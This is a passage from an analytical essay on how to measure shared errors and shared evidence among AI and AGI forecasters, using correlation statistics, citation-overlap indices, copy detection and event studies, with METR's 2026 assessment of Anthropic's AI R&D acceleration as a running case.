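A correlation between groups also exaggerates the correlation between individuals, because averaging removes much of each person's individual error. If every pair of people had an error correlation of *r*, the average errors of two groups of *m* people would have a correlation of *r*/(*r* + (1 - *r*)/*m*). With 80 people in each group, an individual correlation of only 0.3 gives a group correlation of 0.97. Using 0.97 in the formula for the standard error of a panel's average would make a second forecaster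 seem almost useless, even though individual forecasters might differ a good deal. Over all 38 questions, the median forecast was better than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation of the participants' scores, so their individual errors did partly cancel.

The groups also talked to each other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, and then debated them again in a merged group of superforecasters and experts. Errors in the final forecasts could therefore be similar because people persuaded one another. The first-stage forecasts would be better for measuring what the groups shared before any discussion.

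### Did both groups share a mistake, or was it one surprise?

The four AI results all depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. If they depended on nothing else, the chance of all four happening would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 per cent according to the superforecasters and 8.6 per cent according to the experts. If the results had been independent, the groups' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, and both groups must have badly misjudged AI. An 8.6 per cent chance is high enough that the four results alone wouldn't show that the experts did.

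Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, studied the same problem in expert panels. Suppose an expert states the right amount of uncertainty about each seed question, but all the questions share a driver, such as the growth of one economy. If the driver behaves unusually, the expert will miss many questions in the same direction without having made a mistake. In Calleo's simulations, the standard test at its 5 per cent level wrongly rejected up to 68 per cent of such experts. Calleo concluded that one set of outcomes can't fully separate a shared bias from a shared surprise, and we have only one set for AI progress between 2022 and 2025.

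The XPT's climate questions rule out the simple explanation that the participants expect too little of technology in general. For the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

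Combining both subjects in one calculation could mislead. Both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology, so their errors would show a strong positive correlation across all 38 questions even if they were unrelated within each subject. That correlation could mostly reflect which subjects the organisers happened to include.

### Newer questions about AI

Some later forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, which Todd joined as a panellist in August 2025. Todd expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32 per cent at the end of 2026, more than most of the panel did. The best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive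 programming, Todd's forecast of 23 per cent for the end of 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025.

Most panellists also expected METR's stricter time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's figures it was $100 billion in July. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

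The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. Todd reports that AI appears to have solved a problem on that list in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If so, the median was about 28 years too late. Todd, who follows AI closely, had given only a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027.

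A single question can't provide an error correlation, however many people answer it. The survey shows that many researchers were wrong in the same direction, but not why. They might all have looked at the same disappointing test results, or had separate reasons for thinking original mathematics would be hard for machines.

Other groups did not make these mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The scenario *AI 2027* mostly erred in the other direction. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, although the scenario's figure for the leading company's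 revenue in September 2026 was too low ($38 billion, compared with about $65 billion at Anthropic). Resolved questions can therefore identify forecasters whose errors differ from everyone else's, and a panel gains most from adding those forecasters.

The direction of the shared error also depends on what the question is about. In Prieto's 69 questions, Metaculus's combined forecasts underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, there was no evidence of bias in either direction. Some of the questions had little to do with AI progress, such as a group about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Still, an analyst with only the test-score questions would have concluded that Metaculus was too cautious, and one with only the computing questions would have concluded the opposite.

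A much larger dataset supports the point. *The knowability of the future*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 by Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University, examined about a million resolved questions and contracts from Metaculus, Manifold and the betting markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied. But the crowds overestimated the chance of events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated it in elections, according to the Hebrew-language report by Blizovsky (2026), *A Study from Tel Aviv University*. Crowds can thus be right on average and still share a mistake within each field. Their mistake on technology as a whole was the opposite of the one that forecasters made about AI tests.

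The study can't show which individuals err together, because a market price combines many people's views. Measuring the correlation between people's errors requires each person's individual forecasts.

### Questions that resolve ahead of schedule

Some of the apparent lean towards slow progress may come from which questions have resolved so far. In *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, Lehmann (2025) considers events that could happen at any time before a deadline. A question about such an event resolves as soon as the event happens, but otherwise stays open until the deadline and is missing from the data until then. Scoring the resolved questions before all the deadlines have passed therefore counts too many early events, and even a perfect forecaster will appear to have expected them too late.

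The effect can be noticeable even when such questions are rare. Lehmann collected 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 resolved events, of which only 35 had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 made events appear 1.47 percentage points more frequent for given forecasts.

AI questions are especially vulnerable. Solving a famous mathematics problem has no scheduled date, so the survey question could be scored in 2026 only because the answer came early. Most of the LEAP forecasts that Todd scored were for the end of 2026. A forecast that was too low can be proved wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that was too high can't be until the year ends. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue may turn out to be too high. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same limitation, because in it another forecaster scores ten predictions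 five months before they were due. Its forecast for METR's time horizon already looked too cautious by March.

Early scoring explains only part of the pattern. AI far exceeded the LEAP panel's FrontierMath forecasts, and no later result can change that. But early scoring makes forecasters' average errors look more alike than they are, because it selects the questions on which everyone expected progress to be slower than it was. Lehmann's remedy is to keep only questions whose deadlines have passed. For milestones without a deadline, forecasters can give a probability for each year. An analyst can then choose a date in advance, such as the end of 2026, and score every milestone at that date, including those that forecasters expected but that haven't been reached.

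### How many questions are enough?

Suppose two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6 across 12 independent questions. The standard way to find the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 - *r*)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* - 3) for *n* questions. In this example, *z* is 0.69 and its standard error is 1/3. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval for the correlation from about 0.04 to 0.87. Averaging many such forecasters would remove most of their error if the correlation were at the bottom of that range, but hardly any if it were at the top. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.5 to 0.7 would take about 160 independent questions.

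AI questions are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. In three social-science studies whose seed questions shared regions, periods or topics, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 questions carried the information of only 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after accounting for the expert's own knowledge, then no matter how many are added, they carry no more information than about 15 independent ones. These figures apply to tests of calibration, but dependent questions reduce the information about error correlations in a similar way. If the 12 questions above carried the information of only 7 independent ones, the interval would run from about -0.28 to 0.93.

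Chance correlations are a bigger problem when searching a large panel for the most similar pair. The XPT's 169 participants form 14,196 pairs. If they all erred independently and had answered the same 12 questions, about 350 pairs would have a correlation above 0.58 by chance. Inferring shared sources from the highest correlations would therefore mostly pick out coincidences. It is safer to estimate an average correlation for the whole panel, or for a few groups within it, and to let a pair's estimate depart from that average only as far as the number of questions justifies. Even then, thousands of pairs do not make up for having only a dozen questions, because every pair faces the same outcomes.

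### Do the same people err together about AGI?

Even a precisely measured correlation between forecasters' errors on AI tests might not apply to AGI dates, partly because forecasters learn at different rates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes forecasts that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021 to 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. A correlation from the first year would have overstated how alike the two groups were by the second. LEAP asks some questions repeatedly, which will make such changes easier to track.

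The XPT seems to test directly whether short-run results carry over to long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks, such as the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that people who had forecast well up to 2025 did not hold noticeably different views about the long run from those who had forecast badly.

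This finding is about skill and gives little information about overlap. Anna and Ben could both be off by 3 degrees on a typical day, and their accuracy scores would be the same whether their errors had a correlation of 0 or 0.9. The XPT result means we can't use short-run scores to decide whose long-run view to trust. It doesn't show whether two people who misjudged MATH and MMLU in the same way will also misjudge AGI in the same way.

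The result is also weak evidence about skill. Superforecasters and experts had almost identical accuracy, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which makes it hard for accuracy to predict anything. Many of the questions also rewarded people for expecting little change. Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Doing well on such questions may require different abilities from judging when a new technology will arrive.

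To test for overlap, an analyst could compute the error correlation on the resolved questions for each pair of people and check whether pairs with high correlations also gave similar AGI dates. That would still be indirect, because similar dates are not the same as similar errors. A better test will be possible in 2030, when the XPT's next questions resolve and analysts can check whether the pairs who erred together before 2025 did so again over a longer period. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance, and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

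Until then, the best guide is the reason for each error. Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have made a similar error on FrontierMath, and would repeat it if they based an AGI date on those two trends. But someone whose AGI date depends mainly on how soon robots can do physical work could have made the same error on FrontierMath without sharing any of the evidence that matters for the date.

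## What can be learned from the sources forecasters cite?

Most AGI forecasters publish reasons along with their dates. An analyst can check those reasons for shared evidence instead of guessing from how the dates vary. In the weather example, Anna's and Ben's notes would show whether their matching forecasts of 21 degrees came from one satellite image or from separate evidence.

### From citations to an overlap index

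The analyst lists every reason each forecaster gives and the source for it. Many sources only repeat a claim, so the analyst traces the claim to its *root source*, the document or dataset where it first appeared. The analyst then makes a table with a row for each root source and a column for each forecaster, and ticks each cell where the forecaster relies on that source.

Suppose Anna cites the satellite image and reports from some ships, Ben cites the image and the harbour's water temperature, and Clara cites the water temperature and a newspaper's weather page. Anna and Clara share information even though they cite no source in common, because the newspaper took its forecast from the same satellite image. The analyst can't see this overlap without learning where the newspaper got its forecast.

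For any two forecasters, the *Jaccard index* is the number of sources they share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. The botanist Paul Jaccard devised it in the early 1900s to compare the plants growing in different parts of the Alps. If *A* and *B* are the two forecasters' sets of root sources:

Jaccard index = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Anna and Ben share one source out of three, so their index is 0.33. Ben and Clara share both of their sources, so their index is 1. For Anna and Clara, tracing raises the index from 0 to 0.33.

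Medical researchers have a similar measure for whole groups. An overview of a treatment often combines several earlier reviews, and if the same trial appears in many of them, its results count several times. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, found that about half of the overviews they checked didn't mention the problem. They proposed measuring it with the *corrected covered area*:

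corrected covered area = (*N* - *r*)/(*rc* - *r*)

For forecasters, *N* is the number of ticks in the table, *r* the number of rows (root sources) and *c* the number of columns (forecasters). Every source in the table has at least one tick, so subtracting *r* leaves only the repeats. The result is 0 if no two forecasters share a source and 1 if every forecaster uses every source. Anna, Ben and Clara have six ticks in three rows and three columns, which gives (6 - 3)/(9 - 3) = 0.5. With only two forecasters, the corrected covered area equals the Jaccard index.

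Pieper and colleagues called an overlap of up to 5 per cent slight and anything above 15 per cent very high. Those labels could badly mislead for AGI forecasts. If twenty forecasters all rely on one report, and each also cites one source that nobody else uses, a table with a row for each source and a column for each forecaster has 40 ticks in 21 rows. The corrected covered area is then 19/399, or just under 5 per cent, so the overlap counts as slight even if the report determined all twenty dates. The Jaccard index for any pair of these forecasters is 0.33, so both measures are worth computing.

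### The AI Futures Project's changing sources

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for the Automated Coder earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Both used the project's model with their own settings. The model still depended on METR's time horizons, so those were a root source for both forecasts.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added coding speed-up and revenue to the time horizons. Counting only these inputs, the April and August forecasts share one source out of three, a Jaccard index of 0.33. The dates became only slightly earlier, but Lifland and colleagues said they felt somewhat more confident because their evidence had improved. Anyone comparing only the dates would have missed that the evidence behind them was now much broader.

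The next change came from a single document, METR's 5 November report on its visit to the AI company Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

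Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher and named METR's assessment as their biggest source. Before it, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given that milestone only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. From METR's two figures, they estimated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which is consistent with 2 to the power 0.8. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

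They then estimated the date in six ways, with results from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent estimates. One takes the project's existing model and keeps only the runs that match METR's estimates. Another extends a recent rate of progress that is faster than the historical one, which is also METR's main finding. Two use the same self-reports of how much AI speeds up people's work, although one also has a version that doesn't need them. Another extends a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its research AI has automated. The last is a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Tracing sources can therefore reveal overlap within one forecaster's argument as well as between forecasters.

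### Other forecasts in November 2026

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved his forecast to much earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He first cites METR's assessment, then figures from two companies. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most heavily increased their daily use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer. At Anthropic, the AI model Claude led more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

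Patel gives more space to AI's recent results in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem that it solved in 88 hours. He argues that AI companies gain even more than mathematicians from a machine that persistently tries many ideas, because the companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models better. This evidence is separate from METR's work at Anthropic, so it could be sound even if METR's estimate is wrong.

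The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The new date is close to the others, but filling a column in the table requires Sentinel's reasons and the sources behind them.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a later median date for full automation, 2040, in a conversation with Kokotajlo recorded by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI research faster and faster with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50 per cent likely within three years. Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 per cent because he thinks "the evidence we have" is not strong enough to support a higher figure. That phrase presumably covers METR's assessment, which was three weeks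 old by then, but an analyst can't trace it to a specific source.

### Filling in the table

The table shows the sources that the AI Futures Project and Patel cite for their November forecasts.

| Root source | AI Futures Project | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | ✓ | ✓ |
| Anthropic's figures on AI's share of its research | ✓ | ✓ |
| Self-reported speed-up from AI | ✓ | |
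| Epoch Capabilities Index (a score combining many AI tests) | ✓ | |
| Davidson's toy model | ✓ | |
| OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of AI | | ✓ |
| AI results in mathematics | | ✓ |

There are nine ticks in seven rows, so both indices are 2/7, or 0.29. That figure depends on several choices that could reasonably be made differently. The AI Futures Project and Patel both describe figures from Anthropic on how much of its research AI does. These are probably the same figures, but they might come from different charts. The project's model also has its own inputs, including time horizons and revenue, which arguably belong in the table.

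Another choice is how far back to trace each source. METR did the analysis and the interviews, but its main estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both shared rows could therefore count as one root source, Anthropic's internal records.

| Choice | Shared sources | All sources | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Add time horizons and revenue | 2 | 9 | 0.22 |
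| Treat both shared rows as Anthropic's records | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Treat Anthropic's figures as two separate charts | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |

If METR's assessment and Anthropic's figures both come from the same records, the two forecasters have less independent support than the first table suggests. Yet merging the two shared rows lowers the index, because the index counts rows and the merger removes a shared one. An analyst should therefore report the table as well as the index.

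Adding Erdil makes the estimate much more uncertain. If his column stays empty, the corrected covered area for the three forecasters is 2/14, or 0.14. It rises to 0.21 if he considered only METR's assessment from the table, and to 0.64 if he considered all seven sources. Adding Sentinel's unknown column would widen the range to 0.10–0.76, even assuming that neither used a source outside the table. The table therefore provides good evidence that the AI Futures Project and Patel share at least one important source, but little evidence about how much all four forecasters share.

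The indices also weight all ticks equally, so Davidson's toy model counts as much as the assessment that the AI Futures Project calls its biggest source.

Analysts also have to record which document each forecaster cites, because one organisation can produce several kinds of evidence. METR's time horizons come from its own tests of AI systems, whereas its assessment of Anthropic relied mainly on the company's internal data. A flaw in one wouldn't necessarily affect the other, so recording both simply as "METR" would exaggerate the overlap between a forecaster who used the time horizons and one who used the assessment.

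Citations can also make forecasters' sources look more separate than they are. On the same day as the assessment, METR published a second document from the same visit, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's staff explain that they worked from a private version of Anthropic's report and other non-public data. If one forecaster cited the assessment and another cited the review, they would seem to have separate sources, although METR wrote both with the same access to Anthropic.

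Publication dates can show that a forecaster did not use a particular source. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newer measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The AI Futures Project's post and Patel's essay had both appeared by 13 November, so neither can have drawn on that publication.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

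If Anna and Ben both misquote a figure in the same strange way, one of them probably copied from the other, whereas if both quote it correctly, they may each have read the original. Computer scientists use this idea to clean up databases. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example of five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied from a third that contained errors, so a majority vote gave the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

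The method compares how likely each match would be with and without copying. As a simplified example, suppose Anna and Ben each quote 80 per cent of figures correctly, and there are ten equally likely ways to get a figure wrong. The table shows what happens if they work independently and if Ben copies half of his figures from Anna.

| Result for one figure | Independent | Ben copies half | Ratio |
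|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 1.1 |
| Same mistake | 0.4% | 10.2% | 25.5 |
| Different figures | 35.6% | 17.8% | 0.5 |

Suppose we start with a 10 per cent chance that Ben copied. We then compare twelve figures and find that eleven match and are correct, while one differs. The chance that he copied rises only to 17 per cent. If one of the eleven matches is a shared mistake, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

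Shared mistakes in quoting a published report can suggest that forecasters used the same source. These mistakes can be found before any AGI forecast resolves, because checking a quotation doesn't require knowing when AGI will arrive. For example, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment and calls the range from 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval. METR had offered those numbers only as values that wouldn't surprise it. Its calculated 95 per cent interval, for the growth in Anthropic's test scores, was 1.5 to 2.8. If other writers also call 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, they may have taken the figures from Mowshowitz.

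The evidence would be weak, however, because this is an easy mistake to make. If there were only one likely way to get a figure wrong, the table's ratio for a shared mistake would fall from 25.5 to 3. A calculated figure is a better marker. METR's headline numbers were a doubling and 80 per cent, so a forecaster who writes that AI has sped up progress by 1.7 times has probably read the AI Futures Project.

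A shared mistake doesn't show who copied whom, and both writers may have copied someone else. Publication dates help only a little, because people often read one another's drafts. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thanks both Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. That post appeared the day after METR's assessment and four days before the AI Futures Project's forecast, so ideas could have passed in either direction.

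### One source, many citations

Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is, even if everyone quotes it correctly. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that a protein called beta amyloid damages the muscles of people with a particular muscle disease through a network of 242 papers and 675 citations. Those citations formed 220,553 different paths that seemed to support the claim. Few of the papers contained relevant data, and among those that did, the ones that supported the claim received 94 per cent of the citations. Some papers also cited a hypothesis as if it were a fact.

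METR's assessment spread quickly in the same way. Between 6 and 22 November, Cotra, Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project, Patel, Davidson and the blogger Karthik Tadepalli published posts that discuss it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a strong shift towards earlier dates because of METR's findings. Some of them also relied on one another. The AI Futures Project used Davidson's toy model, and Mowshowitz then summarised the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and Patel. These posts interpret METR's estimate but add no new measurements to it, though someone who read them all might feel that each one strengthened the case for early dates.

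The claim also lost some of its uncertainty as it was repeated. METR gave a wide range and presented the 80 per cent as a guess. In the essay, Patel writes that progress is twice as fast as a year ago but leaves out the range. An analyst who traces the claim to its source also finds the range.

This case only partly resembles Greenberg's, because contrary readings appeared within weeks and prominent writers discussed them, as Mowshowitz's summary does in a section on sceptics. Several of the posts also cite other evidence, such as Patel's mathematics results, which would remain as separate rows after tracing.

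### Inferring a forecaster's model from text and behaviour

Forecasters with the same sources may still use them differently, just as two people may judge the same car by different features. In *Estimating Diversity among Forecaster Models*, Parunak and Downs (2012) looked for ways to use forecasters' writing and behavior to estimate how much their underlying models differ from one another.

The simplest way to compare two written rationales is to count how often each word appears in each one. An analyst might find that one person writes mainly about chips and electricity, and another about tests and research skill, even if neither cites anything. A forecasting website could also record which documents people open before they change a forecast, including those they never mention.

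Similar words don't guarantee similar reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, discusses the same METR assessment and milestones as the AI Futures Project, in many of the same terms, but argues against its forecast. A program that compared vocabulary would probably rate the two as similar. Records of what forecasters read have a similar weakness, since people open documents that they go on to reject.

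Forecasters' models are easier to compare when they are explicit. Members of the AI Futures Project run the same model with their own settings, so an analyst can see which assumptions they share and which settings make Kokotajlo's dates earlier. Few other forecasters write down their reasoning as an explicit model, and the project's members also adjust their final forecasts for things the model leaves out.

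### Influences that leave no citation

Patel describes changing views over three months of debates, on and off the podcast. The table can't include those conversations. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, among others, for help with researching and writing much of the essay, and Larsen has written several posts for the AI Futures Project. Larsen may have pointed Patel to evidence the project already used, or may only have helped to explain ideas Patel had reached alone. The acknowledgement is a reason to suspect that the overlap is higher than 0.29, but we can't estimate from it how much higher.

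Forecasters may also cite sources that had little influence on their forecasts. METR's assessment is the first piece of evidence in Patel's essay, but it came out only eight days before the essay, so it can't explain the earlier part of a three-month change. The forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* extends METR's time-horizon trend, but the scenario's content was nearly final when METR first published that trend in 2025. In both cases, a tick in the table would correctly record that the forecasters cited the source but could exaggerate how much it influenced them.

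Mowshowitz suspects that something similar happened more widely in November. Many of the changes looked to him like people catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, METR's assessment was partly an occasion to announce new dates, and the evidence behind those dates was older. That evidence might be more varied than the table suggests, or more uniform.

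### A root source that nobody can inspect

Tracing citations should end at evidence that anyone can examine. In this case it ends at METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed material could help other AI developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, it included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

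Readers of the public version therefore have METR's judgement in common, as well as its data. Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the unredacted version either. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. If METR chose the wrong interpretation, every forecaster who accepted its conclusion has made the same mistake, and none of them could have found it by reading the public version more carefully. In this respect, using the assessment is closer to deferring to METR than to sharing a piece of evidence such as a satellite image.

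The redactions also prevent an analyst from completing the table. Anthropic's figures on AI's share of its research may come from the same records that METR saw, in which case two of the seven rows rely partly on the same evidence. The figures may equally be separate measurements.

### One source, opposite conclusions

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with that position. He argues that the assessment is evidence about the automation of AI research but not about what follows, since an AI might surpass every human AI researcher and still be held back in other fields by a lack of data. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power for training models, which is a different use.

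The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI's help with research explains the acceleration. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. This later speedup might therefore be the same one-off gain from reasoning training, a year after OpenAI's. If so, AI's help with research would explain much less of the speedup, and there would be less reason to expect progress to keep accelerating.

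The AI Futures Project, Tadepalli and nostalgebraist would all receive a tick in METR's row, although each uses METR's estimate differently. If METR found an error and withdrew the estimate, the AI Futures Project would have to reconsider its 2027 forecast, but Tadepalli's main argument would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on the estimate's accuracy. An analyst can partly allow for this by recording whether each forecaster accepts, discounts or rejects a source, and computing the indices only from accepted sources. It is harder to establish how far each forecaster's date would move without a given source, because forecasters rarely publish this.

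## What does it show when forecasters update together after a model release?

We can also learn how much a source matters to forecasters by watching how their forecasts change when it first appears. The release of a major AI model gives every forecaster new evidence in the same week. A *revision* is the change in one forecaster's forecast between two dates. If Anna and Ben both respond to the release, their revisions will tend to move together, and we can measure how closely without waiting for AGI.

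### Splitting a revision in two

Suppose every revision has a part that comes from public news and a part that doesn't:

revision = sensitivity × public news + private part

Public news is what everyone learns from the release. A forecaster's sensitivity is the number of years their AGI date moves for each unit of news. The private part is everything else that changed the date, such as a conversation with a colleague or a second look at old data.

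Say Anna's sensitivity is 2 and Ben's is 1. Over many releases, the news has a variance of 1, and the private parts have variances of 1 for Anna and 2 for Ben. If the private parts are unrelated to the news and to each other, then:

covariance of the revisions = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2

variance of Anna's revisions = 2² × 1 + 1 = 5

variance of Ben's revisions = 1² × 1 + 2 = 3

revision correlation = 2/√(5 × 3) = 2/√15 = 0.52

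Public news accounts for 4/5 of the variance in Anna's revisions and 1/3 of the variance in Ben's. The correlation between their revisions is the square root of the product of these shares, √(4/5 × 1/3) ≈ 0.52, so it is high only if public news causes most of the variance in both people's revisions.

The correlation also depends on how much news there is. For the same two people, it rises to 0.79 when the news variance is 4 and falls to 0.12 when the variance is 0.1. The correlation between two forecasters' updates may therefore be much lower in a quiet year than in an eventful one, even though neither has changed their sources.

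With only two forecasters, the covariance can't show how sensitive each one is to the news. Adding Clara, whose sensitivity is 3, solves this. The covariances are 2 for Anna and Ben, 6 for Anna and Clara, and 3 for Ben and Clara. Multiplying Anna's two covariances and dividing by the third gives 2 × 6/3 = 4, which is the part of her variance that comes from news, and the remaining 1 is private. This works only if the news is the only reason their updates are correlated.

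Comparing dates through their covariance requires the forecasters to share a starting expectation, which AGI forecasters probably don't. Comparing revisions avoids this problem, because subtracting each person's old date from the new one removes the starting point.

### Release windows and quiet windows

An *event study* compares what happens around certain events with what happens at other times. To run one on AGI forecasts, the analyst has to decide which releases count before looking at any forecast revisions. For example, the analyst might include every model that sets a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index and use a window from one week before each release to four weeks after it.

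Choosing the releases in hindsight would bias the result, because we would tend to pick those after which many forecasters updated together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in late 2025, seems an obvious choice largely because so many people changed their minds after it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls it the key breakthrough behind that winter's change of mood about AI.

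The analyst then picks quiet windows of the same length and subtracts the covariance in those windows from the covariance in the release windows. In the example, if the news variance is 1 around releases and 0.1 at other times, the difference is 2 - 0.2 = 1.8. The subtraction removes anything that links two people's revisions all year round, such as reading the same newsletter.

Quiet windows also show how dates drift without news. Someone who gives AGI the same chance in each coming year has to move their median date later as each year passes without it. If everyone's date moves a month later in a month that includes a release, they may have learned nothing from the release.

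The forecasts should come from individuals who answered both before and after each release. They also need a common scale, because someone whose median is 2060 has far more room to move than someone whose median is 2029. One option is to ask everyone for the chance of AGI by the same fixed date.

Releases now come so often that quiet windows are hard to find, and a correlation estimated from only a few windows has a wide margin of error. For example, a correlation of 0.52 across twelve independent windows has a 95 per cent interval from about -0.08 to 0.84, calculated by the same method as for resolved questions.

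### Public and private information among financial analysts

*Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) separates public from private information in forecasts of company earnings. In its model, every analyst knows the public information and has a private signal. Errors in the public information affect all the forecasts, while errors in the private signals make the forecasts differ.

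Suppose ten analysts forecast a company's earnings many times. Their forecasts have an average variance of 4 around the group's mean, and the mean's squared error averages 6.4. The table shows how to use these two figures to calculate the correlation between the analysts' errors, which Barron and colleagues call *consensus*.

| Step | Calculation | Needs actual earnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the forecasts around their mean | 4 | No |
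| Average squared error of the mean | 6.4 | Yes |
| Variance of the common error | 6.4 - 4/10 = 6 | Yes |
| Variance of one analyst's error | 6 + 4 = 10 | Yes |
| Error correlation | 6/10 = 0.6 | Yes |

If the analysts' private signals are equally precise, the private share of each analyst's information is 1 - 0.6 = 0.4. Researchers can fill in every row for earnings because companies announce them every quarter, but they can fill in only the first row for AGI.

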